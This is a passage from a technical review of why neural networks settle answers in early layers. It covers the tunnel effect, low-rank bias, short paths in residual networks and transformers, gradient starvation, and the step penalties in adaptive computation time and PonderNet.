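| ResNet | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The choice of threshold hardly affects the result in the MLP and VGG, but in the ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing it by three percentage points moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. A 95% threshold is also fairly loose. If a network's final accuracy is 90%, the tunnel can begin at 85.5%, so the "redundant" layers could still add 4.5 percentage points of accuracy.

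When Masarczyk and colleagues gave the MLP 6, 8, 10 or 12 hidden layers, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra depth only lengthened it. VGG-16 and VGG-19 both reached the 95% mark at layer 7, but ResNet18 reached it at layer 13 and ResNet34 at layer 20. The two ResNets divide their layers into stages of different lengths, so the layer numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the extractor did grow with depth. The claim that the settling layer is fixed therefore holds best for networks without residual connections.

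The layer also depends on the task. ResNet34 reached the 95% mark at layer 9 with only three of the ten CINIC-10 classes, and at layer 17 with all ten. Wider networks usually needed slightly fewer layers, although ResNet34 didn't follow this trend. VGG-19 needed eight layers at a quarter of its normal width and seven at normal or double width.

### A division that forms early and stays put

Masarczyk and colleagues saved a VGG-19 network every ten epochs and measured how much each layer's weights had changed. The upper layers soon changed much less than the lower ones, and the boundary between the two groups then stayed in roughly the same place. These results don't fit a bias that acts gradually, with training first finding a solution that settles the answer in late layers and then moving it to earlier ones.

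They also tracked the rank of each layer's vectors, roughly the number of independent directions with an appreciable share of the variation. In the deeper layers, the rank collapsed to about the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. Neither measurement locates the answer directly, as a probe at every checkpoint would, but the nearest-centre results are consistent with both. Galanti and colleagues found that the top layers became separable at approximately the same epoch. If the answer had moved down gradually, the highest layer would have become separable first and the eighth layer last.

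So if these networks have a bias toward early layers, it probably acts in the first part of training or is present in the initial weights, and doesn't keep moving answers to earlier layers afterwards.

### What the redundant layers do

The tunnel layers change little during training, but the trained network depends on those changes. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset these layers in VGG-19 to their initial weights, accuracy fell badly. The task itself doesn't require a tunnel, since shorter VGG networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

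One explanation is that VGG has no residual connections, so its upper layers can't leave their input unchanged simply by outputting zero. Even a layer that doesn't help tell cats from dogs has to pass the distinction on in a form the next layer can use. A reset layer might fail to do this, so the damage from resetting it doesn't by itself show that the tunnel helps to work out the answer.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the extractor and tunnel after each task. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first five classes with the first tunnel and 92.5% with the second. The two tunnels were interchangeable, perhaps partly because the second began as a copy of the first.

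The tunnel also discards information. The researchers took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to their layers to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell in later layers.

### One training setting that moves the answer

Two years later, members of the same group found that networks settle earlier when their logits are unusually small at the start of training (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025, *Unpacking Softmax*). Raising the softmax's temperature, which means dividing the logits by a large number before the softmax, has the same effect. They defined effective depth as the share of layers needed before a linear probe reaches 99% of the last layer's accuracy. The table also gives the rank of the logits.

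| Network | Dataset | Effective depth, ordinary | Effective depth, small logits | Rank, ordinary | Rank, small logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 38% | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 67% | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 68% | 99 | 72 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 100% | 78% | 947 | 128 |

The shift occurred even where the final accuracies were comparable. This comes close to testing whether training causes early settling, since the architecture and data stay the same and changing one setting shifts the layer where the answer settles. But the ordinary ResNets needed all their layers to reach the 99% mark, so by this stricter standard ordinary training gave them no tunnel. Early settling appeared only after the researchers changed the setting.

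In their explanation, a network with tiny logits gives every class almost the same probability, and it can lower the loss only by making the logits larger. The quickest way is for neighbouring layers to line up their strongest directions, because the gains then multiply. If each of ten layers stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5, the whole stack stretches it about 58 times. The few aligned directions soon become much larger than the rest, so the later layers receive vectors of low rank. The gradients for those layers also have low rank, which makes it hard for the layers to recover.

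### Low rank as a cause

This is an example of a low-rank bias, a tendency of training to reach solutions that use few directions. Most of the theory is about a simplified network called the deep unconstrained features model. It keeps only the top layers and treats their input vectors as free variables, as if the layers below could produce any features.

In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied this model with weight decay and a squared-error loss. They showed that its best solution does not always have neural collapse in every layer, a state called deep neural collapse. The images of a class still contract to a single point in the last hidden layer, and did so at every layer in their experiments. But with enough layers and classes, for example four layers and six classes, the class centres no longer spread out in as many directions as possible,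 because solutions of lower rank have a smaller total loss. With ten classes and four layers, gradient descent found solutions of rank 5 to 8, whereas deep neural collapse would have rank 10.

Weight decay is not the only cause. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, removed it and showed that depth alone can favour low rank. Their version has no nonlinearities and uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the logits grow. Suppose each weight matrix, and the matrix of input features, has a norm of 1 and spreads it evenly over $r$ directions. Each direction then has strength $1/\sqrt{r}$. After the features have passed through $L$ matrices, the norm of the logits is

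$$\lVert \tilde Z\rVert = r^{-L/2}.$$

With ten classes, neural collapse uses nine directions. For $L = 4$, the norm is 1/81 with nine directions and 1/4 with two, about 20 times as large. For $L = 1$, the ratio is only about 2. Low rank therefore gives a deep network larger logits for weights of the same size, but it also makes the classes harder to tell apart, because all ten centres lie in one plane.

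Gradient descent can amplify small differences between directions from the beginning. In a special case that Garrod and colleagues solve, with $a_i$ for the strength of direction $i$ in the logits, early growth follows approximately

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\approx a_i^{\,2L/(L+1)}.$$

For $L = 3$ the exponent is 1.5. A direction of strength 0.04 then grows at a rate of 0.008, or 20% of its size per unit of time, and one of strength 0.01 grows at 0.001, or 10%, so the gap between them widens. A wide network with random initial weights counteracts this because its directions start to grow at almost equal rates. This may be why full neural collapse is common in practice.

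Garrod and colleagues checked the prediction by training a ResNet-20 with extra fully connected layers on top. As they added more of these layers, the rank of the logits fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though less on CIFAR-10.

### From low rank to early answers

A bias toward low-rank layers could indirectly make answers settle early. Images vary in many directions, and a layer that discards most of them before the classes are separate may lose what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If training favours low rank in as many layers as possible, the network has to separate the classes in its early layers.

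None of these papers proves that step. In the simplified model, the incoming vectors can take any value, so the theory covers only the layers after the extractor and can't predict where the extractor ends. It better explains why the extra layers compress than why the useful ones come first. The results with small logits are also mixed. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, rank and effective depth fell together, but on CIFAR-10 the effective depth of the MLP halved while the rank of its logits stayed at 9. The rank in the middle layers may still have fallen.

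### Whether the effect needs weight decay

Galanti and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 in all their runs, and weight decay is a condition of their hypothesis. Their experiments therefore can't show whether networks would settle at a constant depth without it.

In the tunnel experiments, Masarczyk and colleagues trained their VGG networks and ResNets with a weight decay of 0.0001 but their MLPs with none, and the MLPs had the longest tunnels relative to their depth. So even without weight decay, probe accuracy can level off at the same early layer in networks of different depths. However, this evidence comes only from MLPs on CIFAR-10, and a linear probe is a less demanding test than the nearest-centre rule.

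Weight decay, when used, probably strengthens the compression. Súkeník and colleagues found that more weight decay led to lower rank in their simplified model, while very little sometimes led to deep neural collapse instead. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that weight decay also shrinks leftover directions towards zero in deep linear networks.

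### Why transformers may differ

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) points out that work on collapse and the tunnel has mostly used networks trained for a single task. Large pretrained models may behave differently. Transformers also have residual connections, as do ResNets, which had the shortest tunnels in the 2023 experiments. Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that these connections may affect whether a tunnel forms.

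Language models also choose among far more answers than these classifiers do, since their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. Tunnels were usually shorter with more classes. In ResNet34, the 95% mark moved from layer 20 on CIFAR-10 to layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. If the trend extends to language models, their tunnels would be short.

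## Residual networks and the gradient through short paths

Low-rank layers might explain why plain networks settle answers early, but in transformers the cause might be residual connections. A residual connection lets a signal skip a layer, so a deep residual network contains many short paths from input to output. If gradient descent trains those paths first, it might favour answers that need few layers. The idea comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), a study of image classifiers.

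### Eight paths through three blocks

A residual block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. With three blocks,

$$h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + f_3(h_2).$$

At each block the signal can go through $f_i$ or skip it, which makes $2\times2\times2=8$ paths. They are easiest to see in the derivative that carries the gradient from the output back to the input. With $J_i$ for the derivative of block $i$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, the chain rule gives

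$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_0}=(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)$$
$$= I+J_1+J_2+J_3+J_2J_1+J_3J_1+J_3J_2+J_3J_2J_1.$$

A residual network with three blocks has eight paths from input to output: one skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. The output doesn't split into eight independent terms unless the blocks are linear, because each block acts on the sum of everything below it.

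A residual network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k}$ go through exactly $k$ blocks. The path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with an average of $n/2$. The main network that Veit and colleagues studied has 110 layers in 54 blocks, and more than 95% of its paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient each path carries in a trained network. They ran batches of images forward through the whole network, but in the backward pass they let the gradient through only $k$ randomly chosen blocks and used the skip connection everywhere else. They took 1,000 measurements for each value of $k$. The size of the gradient at the input fell roughly exponentially as $k$ increased.

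Multiplying the average gradient at each path length by the number of paths of that length gives the total gradient from that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of the paths.

A simple calculation reproduces this. If every block multiplies the gradient by a factor $\rho$, paths of length $k$ contribute in proportion to

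$$\binom{n}{k}\rho^k,$$

and the average length, weighted by gradient, is $n\rho/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho=1$ and 54 blocks it is 27. With $\rho=1/4$ it is 10.8, close to the middle of the measured range. Very short paths contribute little because there are so few of them, and very long ones because they carry so little gradient.

Adding up sizes this way ignores direction. Gradients from different paths can cancel or reinforce each other, so the result isn't an exact share of the update. The measurement also covers only the gradient that reaches the bottom of the network, whereas the top block always receives its gradient directly from the output.

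### Deleting, shuffling and retraining

If the network relies on short paths, it should tolerate the loss of a block. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from the trained network, leaving the skip connections in place. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

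Removing one block destroys half of all paths, but mostly long ones. When $d$ of the $n$ blocks are removed, a fraction $\binom{n-d}{x}/\binom{n}{x}$ of the paths through $x$ blocks survives. With 10 of 54 blocks removed, about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, 8% of those through 11, and only 0.04% of those through 27. The network's error was around 20% with 10 blocks removed and much higher with 20 removed. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it moved some late blocks ahead of early ones.

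In the most direct test, Veit and colleagues trained a new network without long paths by activating a sample of only 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference is not statistically significant. Long paths therefore aren't necessary for this task. But because the experiment forces training to use short paths, it can't show how strongly ordinary training favours them.

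Sampling blocks at random shortens the paths without giving early blocks an advantage, unlike the layer dropout in LayerSkip, which removes late layers more often than early ones.

### Two paths that compete for one answer

A path that learns quickly could also end up with most of the answer. As an illustration only, take a model with three weights and the output $a+bc$, trained to output 1. The short path has one weight, $a$, and the long path multiplies two weights, $b$ and $c$. The loss is half the squared error, with the error $r=1-a-bc$. Under gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

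$$\frac{da}{dt}=r,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=rc,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=rb.$$

Start from $a=0$ and $b=c=0.1$. At first $a$ grows at a rate of 0.99, while the product $bc$ grows at about 0.02, fifty times more slowly. If $s$ is the error added up over time, then $a=s$ and $b=c=0.1e^{s}$. Training stops when the two paths sum to 1:

$$s+0.01\,e^{2s}=1.$$

The solution is $s\approx0.935$, so the short path ends with 93.5% of the answer. Other starting points give other divisions:

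| Starting $a$ | Starting $b$ | Starting $c$ | Final share of short path, $a$ | Final share of long path, $bc$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

All three end points have zero loss, and in each case the long path could have learned the whole answer without $a$. It stops learning when the error reaches zero, so whichever path fits the target first leaves no error for the other to learn from.

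The last row shows that the short path doesn't always learn faster. In that row, both paths start with an output of zero, but the large $b$ makes $c$ learn twice as fast as $a$. Gradient flow keeps $b^2-c^2$ constant, so an initial imbalance between $b$ and $c$ persists. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve a similar two-layer linear model in *Get rich quick* and show that such conserved quantities shape the whole course of training. These quantities depend on the initial weights and each layer's learning rate.

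Early differences also persist in larger linear networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that a temporary deficit in one of two pathways early in training led the other to learn more of a feature. The effect grew as the pathways' depth increased from 2 to 13 layers. A deficit late in training had little effect.

### Gradient starvation

The competition in the toy model resembles gradient starvation, in which a feature that a network learns quickly deprives others of gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed a broader theory for networks trained with cross-entropy.

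They demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could just barely separate the classes, a small network learned to use only the horizontal position. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line insufficient, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not make it learn the curved boundary when a straight line was enough. Once the network classifies a point correctly from its horizontal position, that point contributes little gradient, so further training does little to teach the network anything else about it.

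Formally, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger in the data reduces the network's final response to $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with two classes and two linked features of unequal strength, in networks so wide that a linear approximation describes their training. The theorem does not cover how many layers a feature needs, so it supports a bias toward short paths only if the features that short paths can compute are also the ones the network learns fastest.

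Starvation could explain why Murali and colleagues' networks often ignored the clothing when digits and clothing identified the same class. Pezeshki and colleagues reduced starvation by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. The same penalty could be used to test for a bias toward short paths. If starvation makes answers settle early, networks trained with the penalty should settle later at the same accuracy.

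### When longer paths catch up

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, while real training takes finite ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied linear networks with parallel pathways of different depths. With small steps, the shallower pathway grew faster and came to carry most of the signal, as in the first row of the table. With large steps, it also dominated at first, but its share of the signal later fell.

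Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves around a solution. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't settle at a solution whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and the weights oscillate instead. Dividing a signal equally among $H$ pathways of $L$ layers multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L-1}$, which is about 0.54 for two pathways of 20 layers. The oscillations therefore move the signal from the dominant pathway to the others until the solution is flat enough for gradient descent to settle.

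In a network with pathways of 3 and 7 layers, the deeper pathway regained some of the signal, but the shallower one still carries the larger share in the flattest solution. The theory covers linear networks, and Kim and Lee checked it on a small nonlinear network with two equally deep pathways. Rebalancing also depends on the architecture. In the toy model above, the sharpness is $1+b^2+c^2$, which is lowest when the short path carries the whole signal, so larger steps wouldn't shift signal to the long path.

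The relative weighting of paths can also change as the network's weights grow. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) derives a formula much like the one above, but with $\rho$ replaced by a factor $\beta$ that rises with the scale of the network's weights. The most heavily weighted paths go through a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the layers, which is a third when $\beta=0.5$ and two thirds when $\beta=2$.

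At the start of training, $\beta$ is below 1 under a common initialization, so short paths dominate. Once the short paths have learned what they can, the gradient from longer paths dominates and increases the scale, so the longer paths contribute more. On this account, training moves a residual network toward using more layers.

The evidence is thin. The learned scales grew in a ten-layer network that sorted artificial data into 50 classes, and the weights grew in a network without such scales. The theory relies on assumptions from the physics of disordered magnets, and Littwin and Wolf say these assumptions do not hold in real networks. The gradient measurements in the 110-layer network don't contradict the theory, because they were made after training, and the network's paths may have been even shorter when training began.

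### Later blocks as corrections

Another possible explanation for why residual networks tolerate missing blocks, besides short paths, is that later blocks make small corrections to an answer that already exists. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) argued that training encourages each block to move the stream in the direction that lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues later applied this argument to transformers.

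In their image classifiers, this alignment was strongest in the higher blocks. In a network with ten blocks at a single image resolution, the first few blocks changed the representation most, by up to twice its original size. Deleting one of these early blocks, especially the first, caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy, while deleting a higher block usually had little effect. The 110-layer network lost little accuracy in either case. A network can therefore contain many short paths and still depend heavily on its first block.

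Jastrzębski and colleagues also looked at borderline images, where changing the probability by less than 10 percentage points would switch the answer between right and wrong. Near the top of the 110-layer network, the next block corrected a substantial share of the wrong answers on these images, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. So the answers for most images had settled before the last few blocks, which mainly dealt with borderline ones.

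This could produce early settling without any competition between paths. If the lower blocks already classify an image correctly, the higher blocks have little left to correct. But refinement alone doesn't explain why the lower blocks would contribute most to the classification.

### Paths through a transformer

The path expansion applies to any network with residual connections, but attention changes both the number of paths and their weights. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count a separate path for each attention head. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, the number of paths through $k$ layers is

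$$\binom{L}{k}H^k.$$

A transformer with six layers and two heads per layer has 12 paths of length 1 and 240 of length 4. With 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, the average path goes through about 11 layers. Most paths in a transformer are therefore long, so short paths can contribute most of the gradient only if each long path contributes very little.

An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over tokens, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. Dong and colleagues prove that, without skip connections or feedforward steps, each layer can shrink the differences between tokens to the cube of their previous size, leaving out constants. A difference of 0.5 would become 0.125 after one layer and about 0.002 after two. A path through many heads would then carry almost the same vector for every token, which is useless for telling tokens apart.

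They also measured what paths of each length contribute in small six-layer transformers. The models had learned to memorize random labels for sentences, sort eight letters, or find which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of a set. The researchers randomly sampled paths of one length and scored the models on the output of those paths alone. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the path of length 0, which skips every layer, contained no useful information.

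This test directly measures path length in transformers, but it doesn't show that long paths are unnecessary. A path that is useless alone can still correct the sum of the others. For example, if the right output is 1 and the short paths give 1.2, long paths that give −0.2 look wrong by themselves but bring the total to 1. The test also covers trained models on small tasks, and measures accuracy rather than the gradient during training.

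Evidence from training is more limited. *Context Staircase* (2026) studies transformers that start with small weights, and divides the gradient that reaches their token embeddings into a direct path, paths through attention and paths through feedforward steps. The direct path adjusts a token's embedding according to which tokens tend to follow it. The feedforward paths can add more complex information later, as the attention outputs become comparable in size to the residual stream.

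That order is consistent with short paths having a head start. But in language modelling, the direct path can't remove the whole error signal. Suppose it learns that "York" follows "New" 60% of the time. It has learned all it can from "New" alone, but earlier text may show whether the sentence is about New York or New Zealand. The remaining error can still train longer paths to use that text.

Normalization also changes the weights of paths. It divides a layer's input by a number that depends on the whole stream, so the weight of one path depends on what all the others have added. Under pre-layer-norm, the stream grows with depth, which weakens paths that run through several late layers. The learned scales in normalization can also strengthen or weaken a layer's paths, much as the scales in Littwin and Wolf's networks do. Measurements from an image classifier, or from a transformer at the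 start of training, may therefore not hold for a trained large language model.

A low similarity-based score cannot replace such a measurement. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines effective depth by how similar the residual stream is at different layers, averaged over all pairs of layers. Language models with 7 billion parameters or more scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low score as evidence of unused layers, because the stream keeps everything the layers have added and so changes slowly. Even if every layer added an equally large update unrelated to all the others, the score for $L$ layers would be only $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers.

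### Few layers, but not necessarily early ones

Even a strong preference for short paths wouldn't by itself make answers settle early, because a path through a single block is equally short whether that block is at the bottom of the network or at the top. In the network with three blocks, each block lies on one path of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 3.

The same is true in the toy model. Suppose the weight $a$ belongs to a block of a 32-layer network and the other layers contribute only the small product $bc$. The equations are the same whether $a$ is in layer 3 or layer 30, so from the first starting point the short path ends with 93.5% of the answer either way. A readout would recover most of the answer after layer 3 in one network, but only after layer 30 in the other.

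Path length doesn't distinguish network A, which has its ten working layers near the bottom, from network B, which has them near the top. The idle layers have zero weights, so paths through them carry no gradient. Each remaining path goes through some subset of the ten working layers, so both networks have 1,024 such paths, with the same lengths and gradients. A bias toward short paths could explain why a network has few working layers, but something else must explain why they are at the bottom.

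Growth of the residual stream might favor early layers in pre-layer-norm transformers, because it weakens the links between late layers more than those between early ones. A computation that takes several steps would then be easier to learn in the lower layers. The final step could still happen in any layer, since even a late layer adds its output directly to the stream that the unembedding reads. To separate this effect from that of path length, researchers would have to record the gradient at each checkpoint by both the number of layers on a path and the highest layer it passes through.

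## Charging for steps in adaptive computation time and PonderNet

Ordinary training doesn't penalize computation. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced ACT, a method that penalizes a network for each step it takes.

ACT modifies a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, uses the same weights for each item, and carries a state vector forward. The network normally updates its state once per item. With ACT, it can make several updates before moving on, and it learns how many to make.

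### The stopping rule and the ponder cost

After update $n$, an extra output called the halting unit turns the state $s^n$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$h^n=\sigma(W_h s^n+b_h),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The network adds these halting probabilities up and stops at the first step where the total reaches $1-\epsilon$, for a small tolerance $\epsilon$. The last step receives whatever is left of a total of 1, which is the remainder:

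$$N=\min\Big\{n:\sum_{i=1}^{n}h^i\ge 1-\epsilon\Big\},\qquad R=1-\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}h^i.$$

The earlier halting probabilities and the remainder add up to 1. The network uses them as weights to average the outputs and states of all its steps.

The ponder cost of an item is $\rho=N+R$, and training minimizes

$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\mathcal L+\tau\sum_t\rho_t,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the items in the sequence, and the designer chooses the penalty weight $\tau$.

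Suppose the halting probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.01. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, so the network stops at step 4, where the total first reaches 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the four outputs have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The ponder cost is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, which adds 0.042 to the loss when $\tau=0.01$.

### Why the gradient acts only through the remainder

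The number of steps $N$ is a whole number. A tiny change in a halting probability usually leaves it the same, so its derivative is zero, and at the points where it jumps it has no derivative. Graves therefore treats $N$ as a constant and lets the remainder supply the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h^n}=\begin{cases}-1 & n<N\\ 0 & n=N.\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent on the ponder cost thus raises the halting probability of every step before the last. In the example, raising the third step's probability from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the cost from 4.2 to 4.1, although the network still takes four steps. Once that probability reaches 0.59, the first three add up to 0.99, so the network stops after three steps and the cost drops abruptly from 4.01 to 3.6.

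The prediction loss can push the other way. Leaving out the effect on the state, the full gradient for an earlier step is

$$\frac{\partial\hat{\mathcal L}}{\partial h^n}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial y}\cdot(y^n-y^N)-\tau.$$

The first term measures how the loss changes when weight moves from the last output, $y^N$, to the output of step $n$. Training moves weight to the earlier step if doing so raises the loss at a rate below $\tau$.

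Graves found that networks penalized for the expected number of steps, which would seem simpler, could keep the penalty low while taking many steps. Suppose the halting probability is 0.98 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 to 9 and 1 at step 10. If the network halted at random with these probabilities, it would take 1.18 steps on average. Under ACT's stopping rule, it runs all ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the network can make that output large enough to dominate.

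### Step counts on problems of graded difficulty

Graves trained 20 networks at each of many penalty weights. In the parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to output whether the number of ones was odd. Without ACT, the error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty weight of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of nonzero entries, generally faster when the penalty was lower. When the penalty was too high, the networks took about the same number of steps for every input, and their errors rose sharply with difficulty.

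In the addition task, the penalty reduced computation without reducing accuracy. The networks learned to add numbers of up to five digits perfectly at every penalty weight, and those with the highest penalties took about one more step per extra digit, as an efficient method of long addition should.

The number of steps did not always follow difficulty. In a task that required applying logic gates one after another, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. On Wikipedia text, networks that predicted the next character took extra steps at spaces and full stops but not during random ID numbers. Those numbers are hard to predict, but more computation wouldn't help. ACT made little difference to accuracy on this text.

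### Halting in a transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought ACT to transformers. Its model applies one block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different layers, and it decides separately at each token position when to stop. When a position stops, the model copies its state forward until all positions have stopped or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

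On questions about short stories from the bAbI dataset, positions took an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The stories for three-fact questions were also much longer, and many of their positions stopped after one or two steps while a few took many more.

Halting also improved predictions on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a missing word from several sentences of context. With halting, the model took 8.2 steps on average and reached a perplexity of 142. Models that always took six, eight or nine steps had perplexities of 319, 202 and 239, so extra steps alone don't explain the improvement. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that an incentive to use fewer steps for some tokens acts as a regularizer. However, halting made machine translation slightly worse.

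### PonderNet's smoother charge

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed the meaning of the halting unit. Its output $\lambda_n$ is now the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network has not stopped before, so the probability of stopping exactly there is

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

With the same four numbers (0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) and a limit of four steps, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with 0.27, at step 3 with 0.252, and at step 4 with the remaining 0.378. The expected number of steps is 2.91.

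Training runs many steps, scores the prediction at each one, and minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,\mathcal L(y,\hat y_n)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_G\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y_n$ is the prediction at step $n$, and $N$ is now the maximum number of steps. The prior $p_G$ is a geometric distribution, under which the network stops with the same probability $\lambda_p$ at every step and takes $1/\lambda_p$ steps on average, if no limit cuts it short.

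This fixes the gradient because every $p_n$ changes smoothly with the halting probabilities, as does the expected number of steps, $\sum_n n\,p_n$. It also closes the loophole that Graves found, because PonderNet averages losses instead of outputs. A step with a probability of 0.02 gets only 2% of the weight in the prediction loss, however large its output is.

Banino and colleagues say that they don't explicitly minimize the number of steps. Written out, though, the divergence does contain a charge for them:

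$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_G)=\big(\mathbb E[n]-1\big)\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p}-H(p)+\text{constant}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the stopping times are more spread out, so the loss also rewards trying different numbers of steps. With $\lambda_p=0.2$ and $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the PonderNet experiments, each additional expected step adds about 0.002 to the loss.

*Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (2020) had already proposed another ponder cost, which discourages later steps from contributing to the answer. At test time, its model stops once the answer has settled, meaning the leading answer is so far ahead that the remaining steps cannot change it.

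### Parity and longer inputs

On the parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It failed only when $\lambda_p$ was 0.9, a prior average of about one step. ACT solved the task at only a few penalty weights, and its results varied greatly between random seeds.

Apart from an added setting of zero, those weights ranged from 0.0002 to 0.02. Graves's own networks had average errors below 5% in that range. The two experiments differed in other settings, including the learning rate and the maximum number of steps, so the penalty weight alone can't account for ACT's failures.

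In a harder test, the networks were trained on inputs with 1 to 48 nonzero entries and tested on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet took about five steps on the longer inputs, nearly twice as many as in the original task. On bAbI, a transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the Universal Transformer with ACT. Banino and colleagues report that the PonderNet transformer needed 1,658 steps to solve the 20 tasks, while the Universal Transformer needed 10,161.

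PonderNet used about three steps on the parity task when the prior average was ten. Banino and colleagues describe this as a natural pressure towards efficiency, a form of Occam's razor. Training may push the model toward fewer steps even when the prior allows more, but later experiments with language models showed the opposite trend.

### Prices that are too low or too high

Graves acknowledged that ACT is sensitive to the penalty weight and that it isn't obvious how to choose one. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) measured this sensitivity in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, using a looped language model with 140 million parameters that can apply its central block up to eight times to each token. The table gives results for a tolerance of 0.1, with the loss in bits per byte of text.

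| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Average steps per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 1.203 |
| 0.003 | 7.95–7.98 | 1.203 |
| 0.01 | 7.18 | 1.205 |
| 0.03 | 6.79 | 1.208 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.255 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |

The average number of steps fell from almost seven to one as the penalty weight rose from 0.03 to 0.1. The number of steps varied noticeably between tokens only at weights of 0.01 and 0.03. At the other weights, the penalty in effect set one depth for the whole model. The four highest weights had only one training run each, so the exact weight at which the drop occurs is uncertain.

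PonderNet's prior has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues also trained models with PonderNet's loss and a prior that averaged 3.1 steps. With $\beta=0.01$, the expected number of steps rose during training from about 3.0 to 5.6. With $\beta=0.1$, tokens stopped after about three steps and the predictions remained good, but with $\beta=1$ every token stopped at the same shallow depth. They explain that the loss weights each step by its halting probability, so training mainly improves the steps where the model is already likely to halt.

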